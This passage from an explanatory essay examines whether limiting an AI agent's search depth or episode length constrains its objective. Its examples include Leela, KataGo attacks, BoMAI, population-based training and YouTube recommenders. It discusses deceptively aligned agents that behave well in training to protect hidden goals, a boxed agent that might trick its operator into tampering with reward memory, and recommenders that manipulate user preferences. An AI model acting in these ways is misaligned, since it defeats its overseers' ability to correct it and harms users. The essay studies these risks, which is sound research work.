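- One component of the network often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting a single number in it to zero had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18% in more than a tenth of the puzzles.
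- A simple decoder could read the third move from the activations with 92% accuracy.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, traced the look-ahead to the fifth and seventh moves, with the seventh near the limit. The network also appears to weigh alternatives, since it often switched to another line when Cruz disrupted the squares of a promising one. These effects depended heavily on the type of position, and Jenner and colleagues do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position. Still, a program that runs no search can have a planning horizon of several moves that nobody chose.

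Leela's policy network sometimes finds the right move in an earlier layer and then outputs a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the network's top move after each layer and collected 8,648 puzzles where this happened. The network still showed signs of look-ahead on these puzzles, but 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the final output was usually a quiet move. When the researchers shifted the activations away from safe play, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

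Leela's training objective did not cause its mistakes in these puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training targets, it gave the right move 93% of its visits on average. These positions had probably never come up in training, so Leela applied a preference for cautious moves that usually works but was a mistake here. A very shallow search could have helped, because in 97% of the puzzles Leela's value output was higher for the position after the right move than for the position after the move it chose.

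### Does a depth limit prevent deception?

A deceptively aligned agent behaves as its trainers want during training so that they will not change its goals, which it intends to pursue later. A commenter in an online discussion of AI safety argued that an agent cannot be deceptively aligned if it cannot plan more than a dozen steps ahead. The argument has some appeal because such an agent gives something up now for a payoff after training ends.

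In the full proposal, the commenter distinguishes planning in an explicit tree search from planning hidden in the estimate of future reward, and wants as much of the planning as possible to happen in the tree search, because people can inspect a tree's predicted states more easily than the workings of a value function. The commenter also worries that things useful only as a means to reward could leak into the value estimate and become goals of their own. The depth limit is an additional measure.

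Without this other condition, the depth limit does not prevent deception. The one-step planner in the first section waited 20 steps for its payoff. Similarly, an agent that searches 12 steps could cooperate to reach an outcome a thousand steps away if its value estimate is higher for states in which its trainers have left it unchanged. It would not need to work out the deception step by step, just as the searchless transformer does not need to work out a win.

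Such an agent would not necessarily be deceptive. AlphaZero's value function can estimate the final result of a game because it was trained on the results of finished games. If nothing that happens after training affects an agent's reward, its value function gets no such direct training on later events. Estimates of their value would have to arise in some other way, for example by generalizing from delayed payoffs within training, and a limit on search depth would not prevent this.

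The other condition is hard to meet. The simplest way is to remove the value estimate. A 12-step search would then ignore everything after the twelfth step, which would rule out deception for a later payoff. But AlphaZero would be nearly useless this way, because almost no line from the opening position ends within 12 moves, so nearly every move would score zero. An agent that replaced hidden planning with explicit planning would need a deeper search to stay capable, which the limit forbids.

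Training also tends to move planning from the search tree into the network. AlphaZero trains its policy output to match the results of its search. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero's policy network played Atari well without any search, and suggested that it had internalized the benefits of searching. The look-ahead inside Leela's network is further evidence of this shift. A program with a 12-step search can plan more than 12 steps ahead if the network that evaluates the last position can look several moves further.

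Even a strict limit of a dozen steps would let some agents plan much further ahead than others. Twelve steps take 0.6 seconds for the KUKA arm in the previous section and 0.8 seconds for MuZero in Atari, and in chess they are six moves by each player. For an agent that can launch a long project in a single step, they could take months.

### What a depth limit does prevent

A depth limit does stop an agent from working out a long plan from scratch in a situation that its learned estimates do not cover. In the earlier two-door example, a six-step search found a payoff that the value function had missed. The limit matters more when learned estimates fail badly in unfamiliar situations, and attacks on Go programs show that they can fail very badly.

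Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which has a design similar to AlphaZero's. They trained an adversary by letting it play against a fixed copy of KataGo, whose network it could also query during its own search. Their most successful adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. It is not a good Go player, and loses even to amateurs. Its results against KataGo depended on how many positions KataGo searched per move:

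| KataGo's search per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|
| none | 100% |
| 4,096 positions | 95.7% |
| 10 million positions | 72% |

In the first two rows, KataGo had a patch against an earlier trick that made it pass too soon. When it searches 4,096 positions per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. More search helped, but even an enormous search could not make up for the network's errors in evaluating these rings. The experiment varied the amount of search, which affects both the depth and breadth of the tree, so it does not isolate the effect of depth.

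KataGo learns its estimates from games against itself, and Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, suspect that this causes the weakness. An opponent with the same strengths and habits may never expose a shared blind spot. They tested three defenses and trained new adversaries against each. KataGo's developers had added ring positions to its training, but a new adversary still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version when it searched 65,536 positions per move. Another version, trained in nine rounds against successive adversaries and searching 512 positions per move, still lost 81% of its games to a new adversary. Using a different type of network did not remove the weakness either. Training on some rings did not reliably help against others that humans find no harder to handle.

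Value estimates can also fail without an adversary. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's selective search with one that tries all actions equally, and performance collapsed even with a perfect simulator. In Sokoban, using five simulations to try each of the five actions once and then choosing the one with the highest value did much worse than following the policy network without any search. This is probably because the value estimates were unreliable for actions the agent rarely takes.

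A new situation can still be familiar in this sense. The searchless transformer plays well in chess positions that it never saw in training, because most of them resemble positions that it did see. A depth limit would therefore not stop an agent from following a harmful strategy that its estimates already favor, or one similar enough for those estimates to generalize to it. In unfamiliar situations, the limit makes the agent less competent but does not change its objective, just as KataGo is still playing to win when it loses its ring of stones.

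## Time-limited training: when the objective really stops

Limiting an agent's search depth leaves its objective unchanged, but limiting the length of its training episodes may shorten the objective. An agent that trains in episodes of 200 steps never collects a reward at step 201, but it may still learn to act for one, depending on what the training code does at step 200.

### One cutoff, two objectives

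Some tasks end at a fixed time, like a basketball game. In many others, the time limit is only a convenience. Engineers reset a simulated robot every few seconds because it then practices in more varied situations than if they let it run on. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, work out what training should do in each case. If training uses bootstrapping, there are two options for the target at the time limit (s′ is the next state):

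- treat the cutoff as an ending: target = r
- treat the cutoff as an interruption: target = r + γV̂(s′)

The first option drops all rewards after the time limit from the objective. The second uses a value estimate in place of the rewards the agent would have gone on to collect.

Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 at every step and γ = 0.99. The recorded steps are the same whether the cutoff is an ending or an interruption. If it is an ending, the target for the last step is 1. If it is an interruption, that target rises during training to 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, since a reward of 1 per step forever has a discounted return of 100.

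An agent whose task really ends also needs to know how much time is left, because the same position is worth less near the end. Many popular benchmarks don't include the remaining time in what the agent observes. The agent's estimate of a state's value, V̂, then moves toward 1 at the cutoff and toward 1 + 0.99V̂ at every other step. In this example, episodes last 200 steps, so one update in 200 comes from the cutoff and the estimate settles where V̂ = 1 + 0.99 × (199/200) × V̂, which is about 67.

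| Steps left | Ending, agent sees the time | Ending, agent does not see the time | Interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 86.6 | 66.9 | 100 |
| 100 | 63.4 | 66.9 | 100 |
| 10 | 9.6 | 66.9 | 100 |
| 1 | 1 | 66.9 | 100 |

The agent in the third column acts as if γ were 0.985 and the task went on forever. Its designer has shortened the objective's horizon, but the objective still has no end point.

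Pardo and colleagues show that the three versions also behave differently. On a small grid, an agent had three steps to reach a goal worth 50 in one corner or a goal worth 20 in another, and each move cost 1. When the cutoff counted as an ending and the agent could see the time, it went to the nearest goal if it could get there and otherwise stayed where it was. When it could not see the time, it headed for the nearest goal even if that goal was too far to reach in time. When the cutoff counted as an interruption, it always headed for the goal worth 50.

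They also trained a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper to move forward. When the task really ended after 300 steps and the robot received the remaining time as an input, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end, and would have fallen over if the simulation had continued. When cutoffs were treated as interruptions, it learned from episodes of only 200 steps to hop for at least a million steps, or two hours. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports that treating time limits as interruptions also significantly improved results for other simulated walkers.

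The value estimate at the cutoff has to be learned from episodes that continue past similar states. Hopping is repetitive, so the last state of one episode resembles a state in the middle of another. The take-or-wait example from the first section has no such repetition. If training always starts at step 0 and stops after ten steps, no episode contains the payoff at step 20, and treating the cutoff as an interruption only adds an untrained estimate. If episodes start at random points during the wait, some of them reach the payoff. Bootstrapping then carries its value back across the cutoffs, until the state after ten steps of waiting is worth 5.99. Pardo and colleagues recommend varied starting states for this reason.

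Programmers have often made this choice by accident. Gym, a widely used library of training environments, used to mark the end of an episode with a single "done" signal, and most users treated every "done" as an ending. Its successor, Gymnasium, reports "terminated" and "truncated" separately, and the Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* tells users to bootstrap only after truncation. A time limit that belongs to the task itself counts as termination. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, which explains the change, only one of the top four Google results for tutorials on DQN, a standard learning algorithm, handled the difference correctly in July 2022. We therefore cannot tell where an agent's objective ended from an episode's length, or even from the designer's intentions.

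### Short imagined episodes

The Dreamer agents train on interrupted episodes that never took place. The newest version, Dreamer 4, plays the video game Minecraft. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, first trained a network to predict how the game continues after any action, using about 2,500 hours of recorded human play. The agent then practiced inside this world model, by imagining a sequence of states and actions and learning from the rewards that the model predicted. The learning target at step t of an imagined sequence is

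R_t = r_t + γc_t((1 − λ)v_t + λR_(t+1)), with R_T = v_T at the last step

Here v is the value estimate, and λ sets how much the target relies on later imagined steps. The factor c_t is 0 if the task really ends and 1 otherwise. Setting R_T to v_T treats the end of the imagined sequence as an interruption, so the policy can learn to pursue rewards that come after it.

The imagined sequences can be very short. Dreamer 3, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), imagines 15 steps at a time, while its objective extends to 333 steps, measured by 1/(1−γ). *Dream to Control* (2019), the paper on the first Dreamer, found that adding a value estimate made performance less sensitive to the length of the imagined sequences. These agents do not search when they act. In Dreamer 4, for example, the policy network picks each action directly.

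A system can complete a long task even though the learned part of it has a much shorter objective. Dreamer 4 found diamonds in 0.7% of 1,000 hour-long games without ever having practiced in the real game. Experienced human players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions, to find one. Dreamer 4 uses a γ of 0.997, so a reward 24,000 steps away has a weight of about 5 × 10⁻³². Measured by 1/(1−γ), its objective covers about 17 seconds of play. To cover the longer task, the researchers gave the agent a fixed list of smaller tasks, from chopping wood to making an iron pickaxe, each with its own reward.

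### A boxed agent whose objective does end

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) propose BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), a design meant to produce a highly capable agent whose objective stops for good. They worry that an agent maximizing reward over its whole lifetime would have an incentive to take over the world, because it could then give itself the highest reward forever.

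BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types back a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Each episode has at most m steps. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps get a reward of 0. At step j of an episode, BoMAI maximizes the expected value of

r_j + r_(j+1) + … + r_(m−1)

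BoMAI uses no discounting and does not estimate what later episodes are worth. "Myopic" here refers only to its objective, and within an episode BoMAI plans to the last step.

BoMAI can affect the outside world only after the operator leaves the room, and by then it has received all the rewards it is maximizing. Gaining power outside the room therefore cannot increase those rewards. Cohen and colleagues intend this argument to hold even for an agent that knows exactly how to take over.

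They also point out a gap in the argument. BoMAI has to learn how its actions lead to rewards, and it might wrongly conclude that its reward is the number stored in the computer's memory rather than the one the operator typed. It could then try to trick the operator into starting an outside process that later changes the stored number. Past experience cannot rule out this theory, because it predicts the same rewards as the correct one as long as nobody has tampered with the memory.

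To deal with this, Cohen and colleagues make BoMAI favor theories that need little memory. Each theory is a computer program that predicts observations and rewards. A program that uses ℓ cells of memory during an episode starts with a probability proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, ten extra cells make a theory about a thousand times less likely initially. Memory used between episodes doesn't count, so a program can save memory by treating the outside world as frozen until the door opens, unless outside events affect the current episode's rewards.

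The theorem calls a theory benign if the rewards it predicts do not depend on outside events that BoMAI's actions in the same episode caused. It states that as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI uses only benign theories from some episode onward approaches 1. The proof rests on several assumptions:

- The true theory of the world is among those that BoMAI considers. The set of theories must therefore be enormous, which makes the agent impossible to run in practice.
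- Any theory that is accurate enough but not benign needs more memory during an episode than the true one. Cohen and colleagues offer some evidence from a public leaderboard of learning agents, where the better agents used more memory in larger environments. This is weak support for a claim about all sufficiently accurate programs.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer, and the room lets no information out while the door is closed.

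The theorem also sets no date by which BoMAI becomes safe. A later version of the paper, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), gives only informal reasons for expecting good behavior before then.

Even with a benign theory, BoMAI's answers can have effects outside the room, because the operator eventually leaves and may act on them. BoMAI has no reason to steer those effects, but it has a reason to be convincing whether or not it is right. Cohen and colleagues accept this, arguing that people can discover and correct wrong answers by trial and error.

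### Learners that act for a future they are not rewarded for

BoMAI's objective ends because its planner explicitly maximizes a sum with a last term. Most learning agents have no such planner. Instead, a training algorithm adjusts their networks, and other processes may select among the results.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested what such selection can do. They built a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own past. At each step it either cooperates or defects, and its reward also depends on what it did the step before:

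| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more now but lowers the reward at the next step by 1. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per step, and one that always defects gets −0.5. Under myopic optimization (γ = 0), the agent should therefore learn to defect, and agents trained this way almost always did.

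The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains 10, 100 or 1,000 learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Each learner's score was its reward at the last step of the interval, so the outer loop also used only one immediate reward. Yet with large populations and short intervals, the learners often ended up cooperating. A learner that always cooperates scores 0 because it cooperated on the previous step, while one that always defects scores −0.5, so the outer loop tends to replace it.

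Krueger and colleagues suspected two causes and tested them separately. One was that the outer loop optimizes over a longer period than the learners do. To test this, they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximized the total reward over each interval, and cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one step.

The other cause is that an agent's present action is correlated with its previous one, which it cannot see. A test of this used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, with γ = 0 and no outer loop. An agent that keeps defecting mostly gets −0.5, while one that keeps cooperating mostly gets 0, so cooperating can come to look as good as defecting. From a special starting point, which included a made-up memory of defecting twice in a row, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. Without that starting point,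 it always learned to defect.

Moving the learners between copies of the environment mostly solved the problem. Each learner then inherited another's previous action, so cooperating helped a rival. Cooperation fell nearly to the level seen without an outer loop, although it still reached 20% in one setting with ten learners.

This remedy did not work in a more complicated experiment with a simulated news recommender. The recommender learned only to predict which article a user would click. By design, simulated users became more interested in topics it showed them, and its choices affected which types of user returned. When the researchers added an outer loop that selected for accurate predictions, accuracy rose, but users' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. A recommender can predict clicks better by learning about its users or by making them more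 predictable, and the outer loop selected for both.

### The trader redeployed every day

An online discussion raised a similar question about a trading agent that cares only about today's profit. One commenter pointed out that its owner will also want profits tomorrow, and so will start a new copy each day. Today's copy makes more money if yesterday's copy set up a profitable trade. The commenter compared agent A, which maximizes its one-day return, with agent A′, which maximizes the return over ten days, assuming that a new copy of A′ will take over each morning. Over 100 days, A′ should have the better average one-day return, so the commenter concluded that rewarding one-day returns would produce A′.

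Another commenter replied that today's copy gains nothing by helping tomorrow's, because its score is final at the end of the day and tomorrow's copy cannot return the help. Tomorrow's copy could also use everything it inherited to raise its own score and leave nothing for the day after. The first commenter answered that A′ doesn't have to reason about cooperating with its future self, because it simply acts cooperatively.

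Krueger and colleagues' payoffs show that each side is right about a different kind of training. Let "cooperate" mean setting up a trade for tomorrow. Whatever position a trader starts the day with, it earns 0.5 more that day by defecting, so training that credits each day's actions with that day's profit produces A. But suppose a firm runs many traders for months, with each trader's past trades affecting its later profits, and keeps those with the best average daily profit. The cooperators average 0 and the defectors −0.5, so the firm ends up with A′, even though it measured profit only one day at a time.

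The commenters also tried to write down what day-by-day training optimizes. They considered scoring a trader by its profit in the market its own past trading has produced, minus the best profit any trader could make in that market. With the payoffs above, the cooperator scores 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and the defector scores −0.5 − (−0.5) = 0, so this measure favors the short-term trader. One commenter noticed an odd exception, in which a trader could score well by setting traps that cause losses to any successor that departs from its strategy.

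The owner could prevent cooperation between copies by deploying a different agent each day. But the owner would then lose the profits from planning across days, so a competitor that kept redeploying the same agent might do better.

Copies might also cooperate by reasoning about each other. *Non-myopia stories*, a forum post on how an agent could come to care about what happens after its episode, describes an agent that collects stamps and gets its reward at the end of each day. Today's copy might help tomorrow's because it takes its own choice as evidence that yesterday's copy, which reasons the same way, helped it. According to the post, training on daily rewards would select against this, since a copy that helps collects fewer stamps that day. This selection pressure is gone once training ends.

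### What training rewards and what an agent wants

Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* distinguishes the "intuitive episode" from the "incentivized episode." The intuitive episode is the stretch of time the designers decided to call an episode, such as one game or one trading day. The incentivized episode is the period after an action over which training actively punishes the agent for failing to optimize. Consequences after that period don't directly affect the updates to the agent's policy. If training runs from January 1 to July 1, the incentivized episode can last at most six months and may be much shorter. In Krueger and colleagues' experiment, the intuitive episode was a single step, but the outer loop made the incentivized episode longer.

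Finding the incentivized episode requires looking at how the training works, and Carlsmith also recommends experiments. Outer loops may be much weaker than the main training algorithm. *Non-myopia stories* suggests that engineers who adjust a training setup and keep the versions they like also act as an outer loop, but leaves open whether they compare enough versions to have this effect.

Even the incentivized episode limits only what training directly rewards. In Carlsmith's example, an agent trained to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes could learn to want as many coins as possible over all time. This goal might earn just as much reward in training, and it might even be easier to learn because it doesn't include a deadline. Training discourages the agent from giving up coins within the ten minutes to get more later, but it has no direct way to remove a longer-term goal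 that doesn't reduce reward during the episode.

A goal that extends past the episode could even increase the reward, because a deceptively aligned agent has a reason to do well in training. Carlsmith also suspects that longer episodes make such goals somewhat more likely, because the agent gets more practice reasoning about distant consequences, but calls part of this intuition very hazy.

### When "the objective ends here" is true

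For the objective in training to end at step T, four conditions have to hold:

1. The learning target at step T includes no estimate of later rewards, and the agent can tell how much time is left.
2. The rewards before step T do not themselves depend on someone's estimate of what will happen later, as approval rewards do.
3. Nothing that happens after step T can change the rewards that count.
4. No outer loop selects agents by results that their own earlier episodes influenced. This includes people choosing which version to keep.

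Hopper's finishing leap comes from an objective that meets the first condition. BoMAI's room and its preference for theories that need little memory help meet the third. The trading firm that keeps its most profitable traders violates the fourth.

If BoMAI meets these conditions and has a benign theory, its own objective ends as well, because it chooses its actions by maximizing the sum directly. For a trained network, the conditions only establish what training rewarded. Researchers can test whether the network gives up reward within an episode for something later, but one that doesn't could still have a longer-term goal that has not yet required any sacrifice.

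## Recommenders: a short episode is not a short plan

A recommender system, such as the one that fills YouTube's home page, repeatedly chooses what to show a user, and each choice may change what the user wants to see next. A system rewarded for clicks might learn to shape its users' tastes. Some researchers propose a short horizon as a remedy. But "a horizon of H steps" can mean either an episode that ends after H steps, as in the previous section, or a plan for the next H steps that the system remakes at every step. The two can lead to opposite behavior, and *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes both.

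### When actions change what the user wants

Reinforcement learning normally assumes a fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues instead give the user a "cognitive state" θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, and a separate reward function for each θ. The system's actions can change θ, so someone has to decide which version of the user should judge them. A recommender that learns from clicks settles this by default, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. If R(a; θ) is how a user in state θ rates action a, the system maximizes

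R(a₀; θ₀) + R(a₁; θ₁) + … + R(a_(H−1); θ_(H−1))

Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward. In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob currently rates being left alone at 10 and being shown conspiracy theories at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates seeing more of them at 100. Over two steps, converting him earns −100 + 100 = 0, while leaving him alone earns 20. Over three steps, converting him earns 100, while leaving him alone earns 30. The system therefore leaves Bob alone if H is 1 or 2 and converts him if H is 3 or more.

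By Carroll and colleagues' definition, an objective creates an incentive to influence if every optimal policy makes the user's θ develop differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. The system doesn't have to intend the change, so side effects count.

This definition needs inaction as a baseline, but a recommender always shows something. In an example about clickbait, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction, which they admit is somewhat arbitrary. The definition also doesn't distinguish good influence from bad. The same numbers used in Bob's example could apply to Diana, who is tired and dislikes being nudged to exercise, but wants the nudges once she has started.

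### Stay or go

A small example from the paper's appendix shows the difference between the two meanings of H. At each step, an agent can stay and get a reward of 1, or go and get a larger reward once, with no rewards after that. There is no discounting. The larger reward is 2 in the table below, but any number above 1 leads to the same choices.

| Agent | Actions | Total after 3 steps | Total after 10 steps |
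|---|---|---|---|
| episode of 3 steps | stay, stay, go | 4 | 4 |
| replans 1 step ahead | go | 2 | 2 |
| replans 3 steps ahead | stay forever | 3 | 10 |

An agent with a fixed deadline stays until the last step and then goes, since going then gives up no later reward. A planner that looks one step ahead compares 2 with 1 and goes at once. A planner that looks three steps ahead finds the same best plan as the agent with the deadline: stay, stay, go. But it carries out only the first action, which leaves it where it started, and then makes the same plan again. The same happens for any H above 1.

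This planner never collects the reward for going, although every plan it makes ends with going. In the long run it does better than the agent with a three-step deadline, because it gets a reward of 1 per step forever. If the reward for going were 100, however, the planner would have to stay for 102 steps to catch up.

None of these planners has a terminal value, so the difference comes entirely from cutting the plan short and remaking it.

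### Why a moving horizon changes the agent's mind

At step 0, the planner with H = 3 counts the rewards at steps 0, 1 and 2 and ignores step 3, so it prefers to go at step 2. At step 1, it counts step 3 as fully as step 2, so it now prefers to stay at step 2 and go at step 3, although it has learned nothing new. Economists call preferences time-inconsistent when they change merely because time has passed.

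A fixed deadline doesn't cause this inconsistency, because only rewards up to the deadline count, whenever the agent makes its decision. A constant discount factor doesn't either, because the reward at step 3 has γ times the weight of the reward at step 2, whether the agent compares them at step 0 or at step 1. With the moving window, that ratio is 0 at step 0 and 1 at step 1.

People easily confuse the two kinds of horizon. In an online discussion about whether short-horizon agents are rational, one participant meant an agent that cares about the next five seconds and, two seconds later, about the remaining three. The other meant an agent that always cares about the next five seconds. Once they had cleared this up, the first participant agreed that the second kind of agent seems less rational and less competent at pursuing goals.

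Time inconsistency also makes a replanner's plans a poor predictor of its behavior. Each time someone inspected the three-step planner's plans, they would expect it to go within three steps.

### Which results depend on the reading

For simplicity, Carroll and colleagues assume fixed episodes in most of the paper. In the appendix, they repeat their analysis for planners that replan at every step, and several results change.

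The clickbait example follows the same pattern as stay-or-go. A recommender can show ordinary news or clickbait. Clickbait earns more now but leaves the user disillusioned, which lowers later rewards. In an episode of several steps, a recommender that maximizes real-time reward shows news until the last step and then shows clickbait. If it replans with H above 1, it never shows clickbait. With H = 1, it shows clickbait to any user who isn't yet disillusioned.

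Replanning can also make influence last longer. Carroll and colleagues describe Derek, who dreams of being a poet but would be unhappy as one, and an AI assistant that can encourage him. Suppose the assistant's objective scores every step by the reward function Derek has at the end. With a fixed episode, the assistant encourages him until the last step and then stops, but if it replans with H above 1, it keeps encouraging him indefinitely.

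The objective can also change. Some training methods learn a user's reward function once and then optimize it. With a fixed episode, the system evaluates every later step by the user's state at step 0. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist at step 0 and later loses interest by chance, the system draws him back in, but a replanner that evaluates each new plan by the user's present state does not. The replanner also shows news to a disillusioned user, whereas the fixed-episode system would show more clickbait.

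Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and three of them lead to the same actions under both readings in the four examples they tabulate. The first counts only the immediate reward, so H makes no difference. The second forbids any change to how the user's θ would naturally develop. The third requires every version of the user to find the system at least as good as inaction. The second and third are very cautious, and in three of the four examples both make the system do nothing.

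### More horizon, more or less influence

Earlier work disagreed about whether shorter horizons reduce influence. Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by showing that a longer horizon has several effects. It gives the system time for slower kinds of influence and time to recover the reward it gives up to exert influence, as with Bob. But it also includes delayed harm in the total reward, as with clickbait.

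They prove that in some settings a long enough horizon always creates an incentive to influence the user under real-time reward. This holds when the user has only two possible reward functions, the influence is permanent, nothing depends on chance, and the average reward per step is higher after the influence than without it. Any reward given up to bring about the influence is then a fixed amount, while the gain grows with every further step.

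If the gain fades, the incentive can appear and then disappear again. In another example, the system chooses once, at step 0, between leaving the user alone and starting a campaign to change them. Leaving the user alone earns 1 per step. The campaign earns −10 at step 0 and −10 at step 1, by which time it has changed the user. From then on, step t earns 11 − t, so the rewards are 9, 8, 7 and so on. For H above 2, the campaign's total is

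−20 + 9 + 8 + … + (12 − H) = −H²/2 + 23H/2 − 41

and the system should start the campaign whenever this exceeds H.

| Horizon H | Campaign | Leaving the user alone | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | 1 | impossible |
| 2 | −20 | 2 | unprofitable |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | unprofitable |
| 6 | 10 | 6 | optimal |
| 15 | 19 | 15 | optimal |
| 16 | 15 | 16 | unprofitable |

Influence is impossible at H = 1 because the user doesn't change until after the second step. It is unprofitable at horizons of 2 to 5 steps, optimal from 6 to 15, and unprofitable again from 16 on. (The paper's summary of this example gives the reward as 10 − t, which would narrow the profitable range to 7 through 12.) A designer who shortened the horizon from 20 steps to 10 to make the system safer would create an incentive to influence the user.

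Replanning doesn't help here, because the system cannot reverse its choice. A planner with H = 10 starts the campaign because it scores 24 over ten steps, while leaving the user alone scores 10. If the interaction continues for 30 steps, the campaign's total falls to −146, while leaving the user alone would have scored 30. If the episode ended after ten steps, those losses would never occur.

Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which the incentive to influence users keeps appearing and disappearing as the horizon H grows. Influence earns a reward of 1 at every step. Without it, the rewards are a small positive number, then 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on, so influence is optimal exactly when H is odd. They expect such cases to be very rare in practice, but real systems can influence users in many ways at once, each with its own pattern. In their hypothetical example, a recommender can increase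 its reward with clickbait even at H = 1, but needs a longer horizon to gain from getting users addicted. Lengthening the horizon to stop the clickbait could then create an incentive for addiction, and shortening it again would bring back the clickbait.

### What happened at YouTube

YouTube has tried a longer horizon. Carroll and colleagues, citing a 2019 talk by the Google researcher Minmin Chen, say that one motive was to avoid clickbait and that YouTube's tests supported the idea that a longer horizon reduces it.

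*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes how the new recommender learns. A neural network assigns a probability to each of millions of videos. Training raises a video's probability according to the discounted sum of rewards that followed when earlier versions of the system recommended it. Training also corrects for how those versions chose videos. The network doesn't simulate what users will do next, so YouTube lengthened the objective horizon without adding search.

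Google engineers also ran a three-week live test on a small share of YouTube's users. The existing system ranked videos partly by expected immediate engagement, which the engineers replaced with an estimate of long-term engagement. Engagement time per session then rose. In an earlier simulation, the long-term version had also recommended better material than the short-term one. But the engineers had built the simulation so that steering users toward high-quality items would increase long-term engagement, since those items kept users around for longer and users tended to grow more interested in what they had watched and already liked.

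On the real site, longer sessions might mean less clickbait, better videos or stronger habits, and engagement time alone is not enough to distinguish these. Chen and colleagues write of maximizing users' "long term satisfaction", but give clicks and watch time as examples of how to measure it.

*How YouTube's algorithms to keep us watching are helping to radicalise viewers* (Ditum, 2019) quotes Chen telling a conference, "We can really lead the users towards a different state". Chen was describing how the algorithm broadens users' tastes instead of recommending familiar content. Broadening tastes would count as influence under Carroll and colleagues' definition, whether or not it is good for users. Ditum connects the remark to a *New York Times* story about Caleb Cain, a young man who moved to the far right and back while watching YouTube, but offers no evidence that the new algorithm contributed.

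### Later evidence

Companies still train recommenders on longer-term rewards. In a 2024 talk at QCon SF, a software conference, a team reported that using rewards at several future horizons increased daily active users and sessions. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) builds on Chen and colleagues' method and maximizes the expected discounted return of recorded sequences of interactions.

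There is much less evidence on whether a longer horizon makes recommenders manipulate people more. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (2024) compares horizons of one and five steps. It finds that adversaries are more likely to be able to manipulate a user's recommendations over five steps, and that users are more likely to be able to reach a given item themselves. The adversaries are outsiders manipulating the system, so their success provides little evidence about the system's own incentives.

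In *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024) include harm in the objective. They model how recommendations change users' interests and look for the policy that best trades off clicks against harmful content once those interests have stabilized. In a partly simulated test with movie data, their policies did better than the alternatives on clicks and harm together. The test suggests that a long-term objective need not encourage harmful influence if designers can measure the harm, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the horizon. Carroll and colleagues leave open whether today's recommenders have discovered harmful long-term strategies.

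### One-step recommenders with long objectives

It can be hard to tell how long a recommender's horizon is. Carroll and colleagues give the example of YouTube's system in 2016, which chose each video by how much it expected the user to watch in the whole session. Such a system looks like a one-step optimizer, but its engineers keep retraining it:

1. Predict the session's total watch time for each video the system could show next.
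2. Show the video with the highest prediction.
3. Record how long users actually watch, retrain the predictor on these data, and start again.

The retrained model predicts how sessions turn out under the current recommender, and recommending the video with the highest prediction improves on that recommender. Carroll and colleagues show that if the predictions are accurate enough, repeating these two steps converges to the policy that reinforcement learning would find by maximizing watch time over the whole session. But predictions contain errors, users and videos change, and companies filter and reorder the results, so a real system may fall well short of that policy.

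The predicted watch time serves as a terminal value, which the stay-or-go planners lack. Cutting the episode to a single recommendation would not shorten this system's objective horizon, because the reward for that recommendation already includes the rest of the session.

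## Myopic training with far-sighted approval

MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), a training method from Google DeepMind, rewards each action for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer expects it to be later. The overseer can be a person or another AI model, and judges the action without seeing its consequences. MONA therefore combines one-step training with a long-term score, like a recommender that picks each video by the watch time it predicts for the whole session.

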